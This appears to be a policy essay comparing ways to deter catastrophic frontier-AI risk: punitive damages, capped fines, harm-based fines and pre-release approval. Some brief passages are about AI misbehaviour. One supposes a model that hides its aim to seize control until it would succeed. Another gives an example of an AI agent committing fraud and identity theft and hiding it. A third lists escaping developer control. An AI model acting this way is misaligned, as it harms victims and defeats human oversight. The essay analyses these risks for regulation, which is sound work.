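
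Hanson has proposed a more mechanical version, in which a set formula would increase punitive damages according to how many items an accident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that items such as self-improvement often have no clear yes or no answer, and that the checklist treats all items as equally important. These criticisms are fair, but a crude formula in a statute may still deter better than a precise one that every jury fills in differently, because developers can work out in advance what they would owe. Weil would accept a statutory formula if someone found one good enough.

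### When warnings are rare

Weil's proposal works only if smaller harms, which Weil calls warning shots, come before the catastrophe, or if developers at least expect them to. If a catastrophe would cost ten times the most that a developer could pay, warning shots must be at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe. Weil's example in The Cognitive Revolution is a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $10 billion. If the most anyone can pay is $1 trillion, a developer expects to pay $10 billion only if the chance of a warning shot is at least 1%.

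The table below applies this to the running example, with a $10 billion limit on what a court can collect. It assumes that every warning shot leads to a successful lawsuit and that the safeguard lowers the probability of a catastrophe but not of a warning shot.

| Chance of a warning shot | Award needed without the safeguard | Expected payment without it | Expected payment with it | Does the developer fit it? |
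|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 billion | $500 million | $50 million | Yes |
| 2% | $25 billion | $200 million | $50 million | Yes |
| 1% | $50 billion | $100 million | $50 million | No |

At 2%, the developer expects to pay for less than half of the harm it risks, but fitting the safeguard still saves it $150 million and costs $100 million. The developer stops fitting the safeguard when the chance of a warning shot falls below 1.5%. Weil argues more generally that when precautions are cheap, charging developers for part of the risk can still achieve most of the safety.

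That gives the developer a reason to prevent the warning shots instead of the catastrophe. A developer that cuts the chance of a warning shot from 2% to 1%, and leaves the catastrophe just as likely, saves $100 million and no longer needs the safeguard. The formula is meant to prevent this by raising the award as small harms become rarer, but raising it doesn't help once the award exceeds what the developer can pay. Weil acknowledged to AXRP that companies might fix the small cases without solving the large problem.

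Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that companies may not investigate or document dangers if the records could later help to prove negligence. They suggest strict liability as one remedy, which removes the need to prove fault. But under Weil's punitive damages, a plaintiff would want the same records to prove that N was high, so developers would still have a reason to avoid creating them. A legal duty to test and keep records would fit the proposal better.

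Some catastrophes may come without warning. A model that aimed to take control, and knew to wait until it would succeed, might never do anything that led to a lawsuit. Weil hopes that failed attempts, or models with narrower aims, would lead to enough lawsuits, but accepts that nobody knows whether they would. This is the most serious weakness in the proposal, because the models best able to hide their intentions are also the ones for which a deterrent is most needed.

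### Limits on punitive damages in American law

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence, and a strictly liable developer may have done nothing wrong. State courts and legislatures could drop the requirement. Polinsky and Shavell long ago made the economic case for basing punitive damages on the chance of escaping liability instead, but courts haven't adopted their approach, and Weil doesn't expect courts to adopt this proposal either. Weil also told AXRP that legislatures almost never pass laws that make suing easier.

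The Constitution is a harder barrier, because no state can change it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will satisfy due process, the guarantee of fair legal treatment. The Court struck down the award in that case, which was 145 times the compensation. It said there are "no rigid benchmarks", but FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Recent Bombshell Punitive Damages Decision* points out that the acceptable ratio may be lower still when the compensation is substantial.

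In the worked example, $20 million on top of $2 million is a ratio of 10 to 1, just over a limit of 9 to 1. For the release as a whole, the $400 million in punitive damages is 20 times the $20 million of compensable harm, and that limit would allow at most $180 million. In the clinical trial example, the ratio is 200 to 1, and the same limit would cut $2 billion to $90 million. The ratios are highest when the compensable harm is small and the possible harm is enormous, which is also when Weil's proposal matters most.

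Weil can cite an older case that went the other way. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), a dispute over oil and gas rights, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on actual damages of $19,000, partly because of the harm that the defendant's scheme might have done. Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct* quotes an example from the opinion that is very close to Weil's idea of a near miss. A man fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, and a jury could award thousands of dollars to discourage him from doing it again.

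The U.S. Supreme Court's later decision in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is a bigger obstacle to the proposal than the ratio limit. A smoker's widow had won about $800,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. JD Supra explains that the jury may consider potential harm, but only to the plaintiff. Nearly all of N is potential harm to other people. A patient deceived into joining the drug trial could claim for the risk that the system posed to that patient, which is a tiny part of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The jury could consider the danger to everyone else only as evidence of how badly the developer behaved.

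Weil thinks a statute might ease the due process problem by warning developers in advance of what they could owe. A legislature could also have the government collect N as a civil penalty after a near miss. This would avoid the rule against juries punishing harm to outsiders, though other limits on fines would still apply. The penalty would be much like a harm-based fine, except that the regulator could impose it only after a small accident.

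### Lawsuits or regulation first

Van der Merwe and colleagues see a smaller role for tort law, the law under which people sue over injuries. They would rely on it until governments regulate frontier AI properly, then use it to support regulation. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation.

Their first reason, which is also Weil's starting point, is that a company can't pay for harm larger than its assets. They also think lawsuits are too slow, since a case can take years or even decades to reach judgment and most settle before then. And lawsuits deter only developers who judge their own risks sensibly. The companies keenest to release may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, just as the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who has overestimated the prize (the "winner's curse"). A rule that requires every developer to take the same precaution doesn't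 depend on how each developer judges its own risks.

Weil replies that tort law should be the centrepiece. Legislation could settle the liability rules before the first case, so developers wouldn't have to wait for judges to set them. Compulsory insurance would bring in a more cautious party to judge the risk. Regulators would have to estimate the same dangers as juries, but earlier and with less information. They would also have to decide what developers should do about those dangers, which Weil thinks they are poorly equipped to do because the companies know far more about their own models.

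The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability beyond that coverage. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite it as an example of how legislation can reshape liability, but Weil considers it a poor model for AI. A cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, he argues, but it removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas no set of rules could yet do that for a very capable AI model.

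Weil has the better argument where nobody can say in advance what a safe developer would do. A rule can't require a precaution that nobody has thought of, but a developer that expects to pay for the risk has a reason to look for one. Regulation looks better for a known safeguard like the one in the running example. The regulator can act before anyone gets hurt, and it needs to know only that the chance of disaster without the safeguard is above 0.3%. A court can act only after someone has been harmed, and it also needs an estimate of N and a way around Supreme Court precedent.

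By 2025 the two positions had moved closer together. Weil told The Cognitive Revolution that punitive damages for unrealised risk have a "quasi ex ante quality", meaning that, like regulation, they depend on a forecast. Weil also proposed a regulator as a backstop. It would mainly decide how much insurance each developer needs, but it could also ask a court to block a model whose risks liability couldn't cover, such as one with a 5% chance of causing human extinction.

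### Newer work on strict liability

Legal scholars in 2026 have mostly argued over when strict liability is suitable. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) bases the decision on what kind of risk remains after reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. An AI financial adviser fails this test because nobody can control or insure against a market crash. A frontier developer is a harder case because it can do a lot to reduce the risk of a catastrophe but can't insure all of it. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect if it ignores what insurers will cover. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) favours different rules for different uses of AI.

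Weil has worked with state legislators on a narrower measure, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) illustrates the bill with a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. Under current law, the victims would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, they would have to show that a human could be sued for the same conduct, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay, however careful it had been.

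Weil helped write a similar bill in New York, and in July 2025 expected neither bill to pass that year. Weil and the legislators left deliberate misuse out of the new liability to make the bills easier to defend. If a criminal used a model to build a computer worm, the victims would still have to prove negligence or a defective product.

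## The case for fixed maximum fines and shares of turnover, as in present law

Frontier AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois set a maximum fine and let an official or a judge choose an amount up to that limit without having to estimate expected harm. The maximums range from $1 million to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which could exceed $1 billion for a very large developer. Legislators have so far enacted neither a harm-based fine nor Weil's punitive damages for frontier AI.

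### Penalties in the four laws

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The Commission can impose a fine if it finds that a provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules on these models, gave it misleading information, refused it access to a model for testing, or ignored its request to fix a problem. These rules require providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so leaving out a safeguard can itself be an offence.

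When setting a fine, the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, along with any commitments the provider has made. Article 101 mentions neither the damage nor the provider's gain, although Article 99 of the same Act, which covers most other AI fines, lists the damage people suffered, the money the offender gained or saved, and whether the offender reported itself. The Commission could probably consider all of these as part of "gravity". The provider can respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

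California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly regulates what developers tell the public and the state. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, such a developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about its risks, failing to report a serious safety incident, or not following its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

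SB 53 does not require any particular safeguard. The developer in the running example would break the law only if its framework had promised the safeguard or if it misled people about the risk. A developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) penalizes the same kinds of failure as SB 53, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same amounts and also penalizes developers that don't hire an independent auditor every year. A state agency can charge a developer $1,000 a day if it hasn't filed a statement of who it is and who owns it. The governor signed the law on July 7, 2026. It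 takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | What affects the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Nature, gravity and duration of the breach; commitments made |
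| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | Severity |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Attorney General | Severity |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not filing | Attorney General; state agency for filing | Severity |

California and New York both started with higher maximum fines. California cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York made a similar cut after passing its law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximums had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

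A court might treat possible harm or the developer's gain as part of a violation's severity, but neither could raise the fine above the maximum. Concealment can add somewhat to the total because a false statement is a separate violation, but lying can still reduce the expected payment. For example, a developer that drops a promised safeguard might have a 25% chance of paying $1 million. If a false statement cuts that chance to 10% and raises the fine to $2 million, the expected payment falls from $250,000 to $200,000. A harm-based fine would remove this advantage if the regulator knew how much the lie had lowered the chance of a fine. The fine would rise from $2 billion to $5 billion, keeping the expected payment at $500 million.

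The state penalties also do not apply to some developers. SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic reports and forbids them to mislead people about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only those with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing could therefore ignore these duties without owing this penalty.

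### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
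- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Illinois uses the same definition. In both states a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a model trained with fewer does not count, no matter how dangerous it is.

Much of the expected harm from a release could fall outside this definition too. If a criminal closely supervised a model while using it to carry out a cyberattack, the attack would not count, even if it did $50 billion in damage. A thousand thefts of $10 million each would not count either, because no single incident reaches $1 billion. A fall in a company's share price is also excluded, as is information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. SB 53's exclusion of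 such information roughly limits the definition to uplift, the harm a model adds to what people could do without it.

These gaps are less serious because California doesn't base its fines on the definition. The definition mainly determines which dangers developers have to plan for and report, and the maximum fine is the same whether a developer ignores a $2 billion danger or a $50 billion one.

### The bills in Congress

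Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills in the US Congress on December 4, 2026. None is law. One is a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which two House Republicans proposed on July 23 with a Democrat among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July version would have overridden state laws on the same subjects, but the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

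The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets penalties of up to $1 million for each day that a developer's violation continues, for example if it doesn't publish or follow a safety framework. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety, and could owe the same daily amount for withholding information from it. The government could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Ignoring the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who ignored it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

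The bill gives no factors for choosing an amount below these maximums, but it does use expected harm elsewhere. The outside assessors would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. This would require much of the forecasting needed for a harm-based fine, although the bill's fines would not depend on it. Letting the regulator use the same estimate when choosing a penalty would be a small change.

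The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, much like the Rhode Island bill that Weil worked on. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care. Under such a duty, a developer could be at fault for omitting a reasonable safeguard even if it had never promised one.

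### The case for a cap

A harm-based fine can vary widely with the forecast. In the running example, a regulator that put the chance of disaster without the safeguard at 0.2% instead of 1% would set a fine of $400 million instead of $2 billion. Counting the one-in-a-million chance of $500 trillion in damage would raise the $2 billion fine to $4 billion. The developer has done the same thing in every case, but its fine depends on which expert the regulator believes. With a cap, the developer and its insurer can look up the largest possible fine before the release.

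Caps also limit how much developers lose to wrongful fines. In the earlier example, such fines cost a careful developer an average of $62.5 million. With a $1 million maximum, the average would be $25,000, so the developer would have little reason to leave the market or spend heavily on defensive paperwork.

American constitutional law is another reason for restraint. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that this limit binds the states. The most relevant case for AI disclosure laws is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Court held that this would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence, because the money was legal and failing to report it harmed the government only by withholding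 information.

A developer fined $2 billion for not publishing a report would surely cite that case. The government could answer that information about a possible biological attack matters far more than information about someone's lawful cash. Its answer would be stronger if it fined the developer for the missing safeguard, which creates the danger directly. The developer might object that it was paying for other companies' undetected breaches, since dividing by the detection probability quadruples the fine. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on a fine calculated this way. But "grossly disproportional" is a lenient test, and a legislature that wrote the formula into a statute would have a reasonable chance of defending it.

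Daily penalties may be easier to defend than one very large fine. In 2019 the Colorado Supreme Court considered daily fines that had built up to $841,200 against a hotel company for operating without workers' compensation insurance. It held that courts should compare each day's fine with that day's offence instead of looking only at the total. If federal courts took the same view, the FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million a day would be safer from challenge.

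Low maximums also suit rules that developers write for themselves. If breaking a promise in a framework could cost $2 billion, a sensible lawyer would tell the developer to promise as little as possible, which would make the framework less useful to its readers. A regulator could impose much larger fines without this side effect if it decided which safeguards to require.

The case for caps is strongest when the offense is a failure to disclose. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Suppose a required report costs $300,000 to prepare. Anyone can check whether it is on the developer's website, so the chance of detection might be 90%, and a $1 million fine would have an expected cost of $900,000, more than enough to make the developer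 publish. The fine may be too small if an honest report would show customers that the model is unsafe, because the developer would then save far more than $300,000 by not publishing.

Besides being fined, a developer that is caught may lose customers, and people it harms can still sue under other laws. But a low maximum fine can weaken those lawsuits. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down $2 million in punitive damages, partly because Alabama's fine for similar misconduct could not exceed $2,000. A developer facing $400 million in punitive damages under Weil's formula could make the same argument by citing California's $1 million maximum.

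### The caps in the running example

The table applies each maximum fine to the missing safeguard, still with a 25% chance of detection. It assumes that skipping the safeguard breaks the rule, which in the three states means assuming that the developer had promised to use it.

| Rule | Fine | Expected payment | More than the $100 million saved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.25 million | No |
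| First violation in all three states | $3 million | $0.75 million | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, 365 days | $365 million | $91 million | No |
| Article 101, turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | $75 million | No |
| Article 101, turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $375 million | Yes |
| Harm-based fine | $2 billion | $500 million | Yes |

The state fines are far too small to change the developer's decision here. Even if California caught every breach, the developer would pay $1 million to save $100 million. The original $10 million maximum would also have been too low. At 25% detection, the Attorney General would need to prove 400 separate violations to make skipping the safeguard unprofitable, or around 134 under New York's higher fines for later violations.

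Lost business could make up the difference. For a single SB 53 violation to deter the developer, bad publicity and lawsuits would have to cost it another $399 million. That is conceivable for a company with $50 billion in turnover, since it is less than 1% of a year's sales. Still, a law is weak if it relies on customers for nearly all of its deterrent effect, particularly when the people at risk may not be customers.

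The daily fine in the FRONTIER Act is nearly large enough to deter the developer. The total would pass the $400 million gain-based fine if the violation lasted more than 400 days. However, companies may replace a frontier model sooner than that, and a regulator that found the violation in the first month could collect at most about $30 million. The penalty for ignoring an emergency order is a much stronger deterrent. The government already knows which model to watch, so detection is close to certain, and ten days at $10 million a day would cancel the whole saving.

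For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the EU maximum of 3%, or $1.5 billion, is large enough to deter it from skipping a $100 million safeguard. If the chance of detection is 25%, any fine above 0.8% of turnover would be enough. But even the maximum would amount to an expected fine of only $375 million, less than the $450 million in expected harm that the safeguard would prevent. A developer whose safeguard cost $400 million would therefore rather risk the fine. The maximum would also fail to deter a developer from skipping the $100 million safeguard if the chance of detection were below about 6.7%, since the expected fine would then be less than the safeguard's cost.

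Turnover is an attractive basis for fines because it is easy to measure and gives some indication of what a company can afford, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Suppose two companies release equally risky models, and one earns $50 billion, mostly from selling phones, while the other is a start-up earning $1 billion. The first faces a maximum fine of $1.5 billion and the second $30 million. With a 25% chance of detection, the EU maximum deters the developer in the example only if its turnover is above $13.3 billion. The €15 million minimum would cover only a small part of the $100 million saving.

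Any cap also weakens deterrence, because a worse breach adds nothing to the fine once a developer expects the maximum. If the Commission would already fine a developer 3% of turnover for one missing safeguard, the developer could save more money by leaving out another.

### Starting with what the violator saved

Environmental regulators can set fines without pricing every possible disaster. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Policy on Civil Penalties* (1984) starts with the money a company saved by breaking the rule. It then adds an amount for the seriousness of the breach ("gravity") and adjusts the total for factors such as wilfulness, cooperation, past violations and ability to pay. The agency uses the policy mainly to settle cases, and a judge can choose a different figure.

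The saving depends on whether the company avoided a cost or delayed it. If the developer in the example never fitted the safeguard, it saved the full $100 million, but if it fitted it a year late, it gained only the use of the money for that year, worth about $9 million at a 10% cost of capital. The agency's computer program, BEN, makes this calculation and accounts for taxes.

Recovering what a violator saved only puts it level with companies that obeyed the law, so the agency adds an amount for gravity, based partly on the actual or possible harm. For hazardous waste, officials use a grid in which they rate both the potential for harm and the departure from the rule as major, moderate or minor, then read off a range of dollar amounts. An official can therefore take a danger into account without estimating its probability precisely. For example, a missing safeguard against biological weapons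 would plainly be "major" whether the probability of harm was 0.2% or 1%.

The Clean Water Act requires judges to consider the violator's economic benefit and the seriousness of the violation, but it caps the fine for each day of each violation. The total fine can depend more on how a law counts violations than on the cap. Under the Clean Air Act, each illegal car is a separate violation, and Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to a civil penalty of $1.45 billion for selling hundreds of thousands of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests.

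The agency's method does not divide by the chance of detection, and it would need to for frontier AI. In the running example, a penalty that only recovered the $100 million saving would have an expected cost of $25 million, so the amount for gravity would have to be more than $300 million to deter the developer. The omission matters less in water pollution, where many companies have to measure their own discharges and report them to the regulator, than in AI, where a missing safeguard is easier to hide.

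A better version would start from the $400 million gain-based fine and add an amount for gravity. If the regulator rated the danger as major and added another $400 million, the fine would deter the developer unless the chance of detection was below 12.5%.

The main difficulty is measuring what the developer saved. The cost of running a safeguard is fairly easy to estimate, but skipping it may also let a developer release its model three months before a rival, and the customers it wins could be worth more than the safeguard would have cost. BEN is much better at estimating the cost of a safeguard than the value of an earlier release.

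The European Commission could use a method like this without a new law, as long as the fine stayed within 3% of turnover. Its 2006 guidelines on antitrust fines already let it raise a fine above what the offender gained, if it can estimate the gain. The three state attorneys general could not use the method, because $1 million is too little to recover even the cost of the safeguard.

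## The case against pricing expected harm: approval before release, or liability only for proven harm

A regulator that doesn't trust estimates of expected harm can instead require developers to get approval before releasing a model, or wait until a model causes harm and make the developer pay for the damage. Supporters of approval mostly think fines are too weak for a danger this large, while supporters of liability only for proven harm mostly think the danger is too uncertain to justify a fine.

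### When the developer and the public disagree about the risk

The most careful economic argument for approval comes from Guerreiro and colleagues. Their model has one developer, a large population and two periods. In the first period, the developer can sell its AI system to everyone or test it on a limited number of people. In the second, it releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. Each user benefits, but the system may harm everyone, including people who never use it, and the harm to each person grows with the number of users.

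Nobody knows how large the harm will be. The developer is more optimistic than the public, and neither persuades the other. The regulator shares the public's view and can't observe the developer's. A test may produce information that everyone can see, and a larger test is more likely to do so.

Without regulation, the developer counts only the harm it suffers. If there are N households, the total harm is N + 1 times as large. A release is therefore socially worthwhile only if the benefit to each user is at least N + 1 times the harm that one more user does to each person.

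The usual remedy is a corrective tax equal to the harm done to others. If the developer and the public agree about the risk, a tax on the actual damage works perfectly. But an optimistic developer expects to pay less than the public expects it to pay, so it releases systems that the public would hold back. A developer that thinks its system is harmless ignores the tax.

In the running example, suppose the developer thinks the chance of disaster is a tenth of the regulator's figure, or 0.1% without the safeguard and 0.01% with it. Even if it were certain to pay the full $50 billion in damages after a disaster, it would expect the safeguard to save it only $45 million, so it would not spend $100 million on one. A $2 billion fine for leaving out the safeguard would still give it reason to include one, because it would expect to pay $500 million for leaving it out however unlikely it thought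 a disaster was, as long as it believed the 25% chance of detection.

That fine resembles the paper's other tax, which the regulator charges in advance using its own estimate of harm. This tax works well for the final release. Its exact formula corrects for the developer's optimism, but only because the developer underestimates its own share of the harm, which is that of one person in a population of millions.

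The tax fails at the testing stage because a developer that is optimistic about a test values it more than the public does and wants to expose more people to it. Suppose a release that passes its test is worth $150 million. The regulator thinks the chance of passing is 30% and the developer thinks it is 90%, so the test is worth $45 million to the public and $135 million to the developer. If the test carries $60 million of expected harm, the public is better off without it, but a developer taxed $60 million would still run it.

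Adding $90 million to the tax would stop this developer. It would also stop a more cautious developer, which puts the chance of passing at 50%, from running a much safer test. That test is worth running at $30 million of expected harm, but the addition would raise the tax on it to $120 million, and the cautious developer values it at only $75 million. The regulator would need a different tax for each developer, and developers won't reveal how optimistic they are if doing so raises their tax.

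### Testing first, then release or withdrawal

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule in two stages that doesn't depend on what the developer believes. The regulator first decides whether the risk is low enough for an immediate release. If not, it limits the test to this many people:

[α × Λ × N/κ]^(1/(1 − α)) × κ, up to a maximum of κ

Here κ is the number of testers that guarantees an informative result, and α measures how much the chance of learning something depends on the size of the test. Λ is the public's expected gain from what the test might reveal, divided by the net cost of exposing one more person to the system now. The test can therefore be larger when the public could learn a lot from it, and has to be smaller when the system is more dangerous.

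After the test, the regulator either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. An optimistic developer wants a bigger test than the rule allows, so it runs the largest one permitted, which is the size the public wanted. The rule also works when the developer can pay no more than its revenue, whereas a tax on actual damage does not. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority created a similar scheme in 2015, a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms try new products on a limited group of customers, and more than 50 other regulators have since adopted the idea.

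The argument is strong for harms that show up in a test and stop when the developer withdraws the product. A trial with 10,000 users might show how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but it would almost never show whether the chance of a single $50 billion disaster is 1% or 0.1%. Expert attackers, whom the paper also counts as testers, can do better because they deliberately search for rare failures. The paper also assumes that withdrawal ends the harm, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

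The paper also notes that a tax could copy the two-stage rule if it took all the developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from the approved plan. So the difference is that a harm-based fine lets the developer pay and go ahead, while approval leaves that decision to the regulator.

### Prices against quantities

The economist Martin Weitzman asked a more general version of the question in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If a regulator is unsure of firms' costs, should it charge a price and let each firm decide how much to do, or should it fix the amount? As Guerreiro and colleagues summarise the answer, fixing the amount is better when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits. (A marginal cost or benefit is that of one more unit.)

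Suppose a developer can choose what percentage of dangerous requests its model blocks. Each extra percentage point costs $1 million more than the one before and brings $4 million less benefit. The regulator could charge for every point the developer leaves unblocked, and the developer would keep improving the safeguard until the next point cost more than the charge.

If every point costs $3 million more than the regulator expected, a developer facing the charge stops three points short of the regulator's target. The best level, given the higher cost, is only 0.6 points short of that target. The charge therefore misses the best level by 2.4 points and loses $14.4 million, while a fixed target misses it by 0.6 points and loses $0.9 million. If the two slopes were swapped, the charge would lose less than $0.1 million and the fixed target would still lose $0.9 million.

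The general formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is σ²(c − b)/(2c²), where c is how steeply the marginal cost rises, b is how steeply the marginal benefit falls, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs. For AI, the marginal benefit probably falls steeply where a safeguard can make an attack impossible, such as by withholding an essential step in making a biological weapon. That steepness favours a fixed requirement. The marginal benefit falls more gradually for fraud, where each blocked scam saves about as much as the last, so a charge looks better there.

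Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula, provided it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs. A regulator that overestimates the harm will set either the charge or the target too high, and in both cases the developer will do too much to reduce the harm. Uncertain forecasts of harm are therefore not a good reason to prefer approval to a fine, although people often give them as one.

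### Risk thresholds

A regulator could set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, rather than judge each release from scratch. For example, it might forbid a release that raises the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold.

Other industries do this with numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Engineers can support such figures with decades of records on how often parts fail, but AI evaluators have nothing comparable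 for a disaster that has never happened.

Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, which are abilities that a model must not have unless the developer adds further protection. A company might decide what chance of a biological attack is acceptable, work out which abilities would push the chance above that level, and test for those abilities. They would use the amount of computing used in training only to pick out models that need a closer look, because it is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger.

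In the running example, a 0.3% limit on the chance of disaster would lead to the right decision. It would rule out release without the safeguard, where the chance is 1%, and allow release with it, where the chance is 0.1%. Any limit between those two figures would do the same, so the regulator wouldn't need the precise estimate that a harm-based fine requires.

A fixed limit works badly if safeguards cost some developers much more than others. The developer whose safeguard would cost $600 million and prevent $450 million of expected harm would have to install it under the 0.3% limit, at a net loss to society of $150 million. The limit also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues warn. A developer whose honest estimate was 0.35% could save $100 million by finding a method that gave 0.29%.

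### Approval schemes and the bills in Congress

American drug approval began after a mass poisoning in 1937 that killed more than 100 people. A company had sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and the liquid contained a chemical used in antifreeze. In 1938, Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

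*Certified Safe* (2024) retells this history and proposes an approval scheme for frontier AI, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission to begin training a model with more than a certain amount of computing. During training, the regulator would list what the developer had to show before release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each item. If the model passed, the developer would get a document stating how it could release the model and which safety measures had to continue afterwards.

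Some developers once supported requiring approval before release. OpenAI openly called for licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. But the US government later opposed state rules for frontier AI because it feared they would slow development.

By late 2026, Congress was again considering approval before release. Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would, in effect, write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Independent organisations would do the testing.

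A draft bill from Anthropic would make it much harder to stop a release. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model and make a detailed case that it was dangerous. The court would not have to defer to the department or the outside evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

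| Proposal | Who tests the model | How the government can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By not approving it |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The regulator can block dangerous models |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators that certify themselves | The Commerce Department must win in court |

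The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, because it then decides who loses. Suppose nobody can tell whether the chance of disaster without the safeguard is 0.2% or 1%. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, as an aircraft maker does, it will have to add the safeguard. If the government has to show that the model is dangerous, it will probably lose, and the developer can skip the safeguard. Neither procedure improves the estimate of the risk.

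There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because officials could block a model for political reasons. Hashim writes that Anthropic has been the target of "a capricious executive branch". But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft instructs the court to consider the harm from blocking a model and not the harm from failing to block it. This is slightly overstated, since the department would have to describe the danger in its petition. Still, in the running example, the order would cost the developer $100 million and spare other people $450 million in expected harm, and a court should have clear instructions to weigh both.

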